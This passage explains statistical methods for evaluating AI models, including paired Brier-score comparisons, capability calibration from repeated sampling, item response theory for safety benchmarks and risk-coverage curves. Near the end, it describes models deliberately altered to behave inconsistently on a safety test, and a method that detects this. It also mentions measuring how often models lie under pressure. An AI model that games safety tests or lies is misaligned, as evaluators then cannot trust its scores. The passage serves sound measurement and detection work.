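$$\mathrm{Var}(d)=4q(1-q)(m-p)^2$$

By one calculation, detecting an average advantage of 0.02 takes about 350 forecasts if the events are evenly balanced and the forecasts differ from the price by 15 points. Detecting an advantage of 0.01 takes four times as many.

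The share of other models that answered a trivia question correctly can serve as a baseline for a model's confidence on that question. It may be the closest substitute for a market price, since no market covers such questions. To beat this baseline, the confidence would need to reflect something about the model's own strengths that the other models' results don't show.

### Paired differences on shared questions

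Comparing two models on the same questions removes the differences in difficulty between two tests. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* does this for six models on markets from Polymarket. If $I$ is the set of markets that both A and B forecast, the paired difference is

$$\Delta_{A-B}=\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I}\Bigl[(p_i^A-o_i)^2-(p_i^B-o_i)^2\Bigr]$$

A negative value favours A. To find the interval, the researchers drew new sets of markets at random from $I$, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the difference each time.

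On markets that resolved from the end of June 2025 onward, Qwen2.5-32B's Brier score was 0.024 better than the 7-billion-parameter version's. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.009 worse than the older Opus 4.1, a small but statistically clear difference. The subject of the question mattered much more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.126 on weather and 0.195 on sports, so a slightly different mix of subjects could easily have outweighed the difference between the two Opus models.

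Pairing also makes a comparison more precise. Suppose a developer corrects the two-group model so that it states 60% confidence on hard questions instead of 90%. On the test with 100 hard questions, its Brier score improves by 0.009. If the developer runs the two versions on separate tests of the same composition, the margin of error is about 0.011, so the improvement could be chance. If both versions state their confidence in the same 1,000 answers, their scores on the easy questions are identical and the margin falls to about 0.006, which is smaller than the improvement.

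Two models that answer the same factual questions can still get different ones right, so the paired difference in their Brier scores reflects both their accuracy and the quality of their confidence figures. Pairing isolates the quality of the confidence figures only when both sets of figures refer to the same answers.

### Asking the same question many times

The two-group model gets 60 of 100 hard questions right. It might have a 60% chance on each one, or it might consistently answer 60 of them right and the other 40 wrong. One answer per question can't distinguish these cases, so the tester samples many answers to each question and uses the share that are right to estimate the model's chance of success on it.

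Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, use this estimate as the target for confidence. They call the result capability calibration, because it measures whether a model knows how likely it is to solve a question, rather than whether one particular answer is right. If $s_i$ is the confidence for question $i$ and $\mu_i$ the true chance of success, then

$$\frac1N\sum_i(s_i-\mu_i)^2=\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Brier}]-\frac1N\sum_i\mu_i(1-\mu_i)$$

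The last term is the variation in the model's answers to the same question. In the first case above, it is 0.24. Subtracting it from the hard questions' Brier score of 0.33 leaves a capability error of 0.09, the square of the 30-point gap. In the second case, the model always gives the same result on a given question, so the term is 0 and the capability error is the full 0.33. Lowering every confidence to 60% would remove the capability error in the first case but leave 0.24 in the second. To remove the rest, the model would need to distinguish the 40 wrong answers from the right ones.

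A limited number of samples adds error of its own. With $k$ answers per question, the estimate $\hat\mu_i$ varies around $\mu_i$ with variance $\mu_i(1-\mu_i)/k$, and this variance adds to the measured score. Ten answers per question would raise the error in the first case from 0.09 to 0.114 on average. The researchers correct for this by subtracting

$$\frac{\hat\mu_i(1-\hat\mu_i)}{k-1}$$

from each question's squared error. The divisor is $k-1$ because $\hat\mu_i(1-\hat\mu_i)$ is itself slightly too small on average, by a factor of $(k-1)/k$.

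The correction is the same for every confidence method tested on the same answers, so it doesn't change their ranking, but it does affect comparisons between hard and easy questions. With ten answers per question, the bias is 0.024 on the hard questions and 0.001 on the easy ones, which exaggerates the difference between them. Yang, Wu and colleagues used 100 answers per question, enough to give stable results in their tests. For a question the model gets right half the time, the estimate of its accuracy still has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

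Their results suggest that real models are closer to the second case. Qwen3-8B answered 60% of TriviaQA questions correctly, which gives a total variance of 0.24. The score they report for random confidence figures implies that variation between answers to the same question accounts for only about 0.05 of that 0.24. The rest comes from differences between questions.

Tasks also differ in how much their questions vary in difficulty. The models in the NIST study scored about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table" (word problems about simple tables) and "Formal Fallacies" (judging whether arguments are valid). Compared with Formal Fallacies, their results on the table task were more consistent within each question but varied more between questions. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, recommend separating these two kinds of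 variation.

Repeated sampling doesn't make scores from different tests comparable. After recalibration, Qwen3-8B's stated confidence had a capability error of 0.027 on SimpleQA Verified, a set of very hard factual questions, and 0.166 on TriviaQA. Small models rarely get SimpleQA questions right, so a confidence close to 0 is about right for nearly every question. Capability scores therefore also need to be split into strata and compared with reference forecasts.

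### How much information a question carries

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, measures how much each question helps to tell test-takers apart. In a common version, a model of ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $b$ correctly with probability

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

where $a$, the question's discrimination, sets how sharply the probability rises with ability. (Discrimination here is a property of the question, unlike the discrimination that AUROC measures.) The rise is $a\,p(1-p)$ per unit of ability, and the outcome has variance $p(1-p)$. Information is the square of the rise divided by the variance:

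$$I=\frac{[a\,p(1-p)]^2}{p(1-p)}=a^2p(1-p)$$

In the simplest model, $a$ is 1 for every question, so the information is $p(1-p)$. A question that a model gets right half the time provides 0.25, and one it gets right 99% of the time provides 0.0099, about one twenty-fifth as much. In the two-group example, the 900 easy questions together provide as much information as 37 hard ones.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, estimated these values for eight safety benchmarks from the responses of up to 192 models. They then tested other models adaptively, using a program that updated its estimate of a model's ability after each response and picked the most informative question for that level. On three benchmarks that test when models refuse requests, about ten questions chosen this way estimated the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random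 questions. Adaptive testing cut the cost of running those benchmarks by 97% to 99%.

They also built a fixed set of 25 truthfulness questions to estimate scores on the 817-question TruthfulQA. The typical error was 0.052, compared with 0.065 for 25 randomly selected questions.

The advantage of adaptive selection disappears quickly as tests get longer. With 50 questions, random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) had similarly mixed results. Six of the 5,694 questions in AIR-Bench 2024 nearly reproduced its full ranking of models, but on SafetyBench, about 560 random questions gave a more accurate ranking than over 3,000 adaptively chosen ones.

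The values also depend on which models supplied the responses, and may not hold for later models. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) found that two ways of calculating information could favour different questions. The correlation between the two calculations ranged from 0.28 to −0.40, depending on the ability level.

Ability estimates near the top of a test need particular caution. Spagliardi and colleagues tested 77 models on 1,000 hostile prompts, and 67 of the models responded safely more than 95% of the time. Their ability estimates under item response theory still varied widely. A model that scored 95.7%, with 43 unsafe responses, was almost five units of ability below one that scored 99.9%, with one unsafe response. The difference between the two models is probably real, but its exact size depends on that single unsafe response.

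A question set chosen for information is also a poor sample for measuring average calibration. It over-represents questions that models get right about half the time, so it would overstate the two-group model's average gap. The tester can use it to study hard questions, but should weight the results by how common such questions are.

Easy questions remain useful for detecting unusual behaviour. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to be extremely cautious on only some of a safety test's prompts. The altered models then passed some difficult questions while failing easier ones. The method detected this pattern in at least 80% of runs, but also wrongly flagged 10% of unaltered models.

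### Risk-coverage curves

Grimbly's coverage-to-match-risk is one point on a risk-coverage curve. The curve plots a model's error rate (risk) against the share of questions it answers (coverage), adding answers in order from most to least confident.

| Coverage | Risk, one tenth of questions hard | Risk, half of questions hard |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 1.0% | 18.3% |
| 95% | 3.1% | 19.5% |
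| 100% | 4.9% | 20.5% |

On the first test, the two-group model's risk rises steeply once coverage passes 90% and begins to include the hard questions. On the hard questions alone, its risk is 40% at every level of coverage.

Users can choose a point on the curve by weighing the harm of an error against the effort of checking. Suppose checking an answer always catches any error. Checking the 100 hard answers catches 40 errors, or one for every 2.5 checks. Checking the 900 easy answers catches nine, or one for every 100 checks. Checking only the hard answers therefore makes sense for a user who would do more than 2.5 checks, but fewer than 100, to avoid one error. A translator might accept the errors, while a pharmacist might check every answer.

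Calibration scores can't supply this information, because recalibration doesn't change the curve if it keeps the answers in the same order, as Grimbly's did. Good calibration does help users set a threshold, because they then know what error rate to expect at a given confidence.

Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, where smaller is better, but this area also depends on the share of hard questions. The two-group model's area is 0.012 when a tenth of the questions are hard and 0.40 when all of them are. Grimbly also reports how much the area exceeds that of a perfect ranking of the same answers, which adjusts for accuracy but still depends on which questions are in the test. Publishing a curve for each stratum avoids this problem.

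### The costs of stratifying

Dividing a test into strata leaves fewer questions in each, so two or three large strata will often be more useful than ten small ones. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Opus 4.1 had a Brier score of 0.102 on geopolitics and Opus 4.6 scored 0.229, but the category had only 34 questions. A few surprising events could produce much of that gap. The paper marks results from fewer than 20 questions as showing only a direction.

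Easy strata need large samples because a model that makes no errors on 100 easy questions could still have an error rate of almost 4%. Honesty tests also need large samples when lies are rare. If a model lies in 20 of 500 pressured cases, its lie rate is 4%, with an interval from 2.6% to 6.1%, so a difference of one percentage point between two such models is weak evidence that one lies less often.

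On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, NIST found only a weak relationship between the difficulty that question writers assigned and how hard the questions were for 22 models. Questions labelled undergraduate level were, on average, about as hard for the models as those labelled expert level.

A tester who rates difficulty by other models' errors must choose which models to use. Grimbly's results for African languages varied widely, partly because the study rated difficulty in two ways. The rating based on older models predicts each tested model's errors less well, so it may correct too little for difficulty. The rating based on the other models in the study may correct too much, because those models make many of the same mistakes. When two reasonable ratings give such different results, the tester should report both.

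Hard questions can also become easy as models improve. If a new version of the two-group model gets 95 of the 100 hard questions right, the hard stratum will contain only five errors, and its true error rate could be anywhere from 2% to 11%. The tester could move the questions that have become easy to the easy stratum, but the hard stratum's scores would no longer be comparable with earlier ones.

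A better solution is to keep the old strata and add a new one with harder questions, then run both the old and new models on it. This makes every update more expensive, and it isn't always possible because companies withdraw old models. Testers can at least save every answer and confidence figure so they can regroup the old questions later without running the model again.
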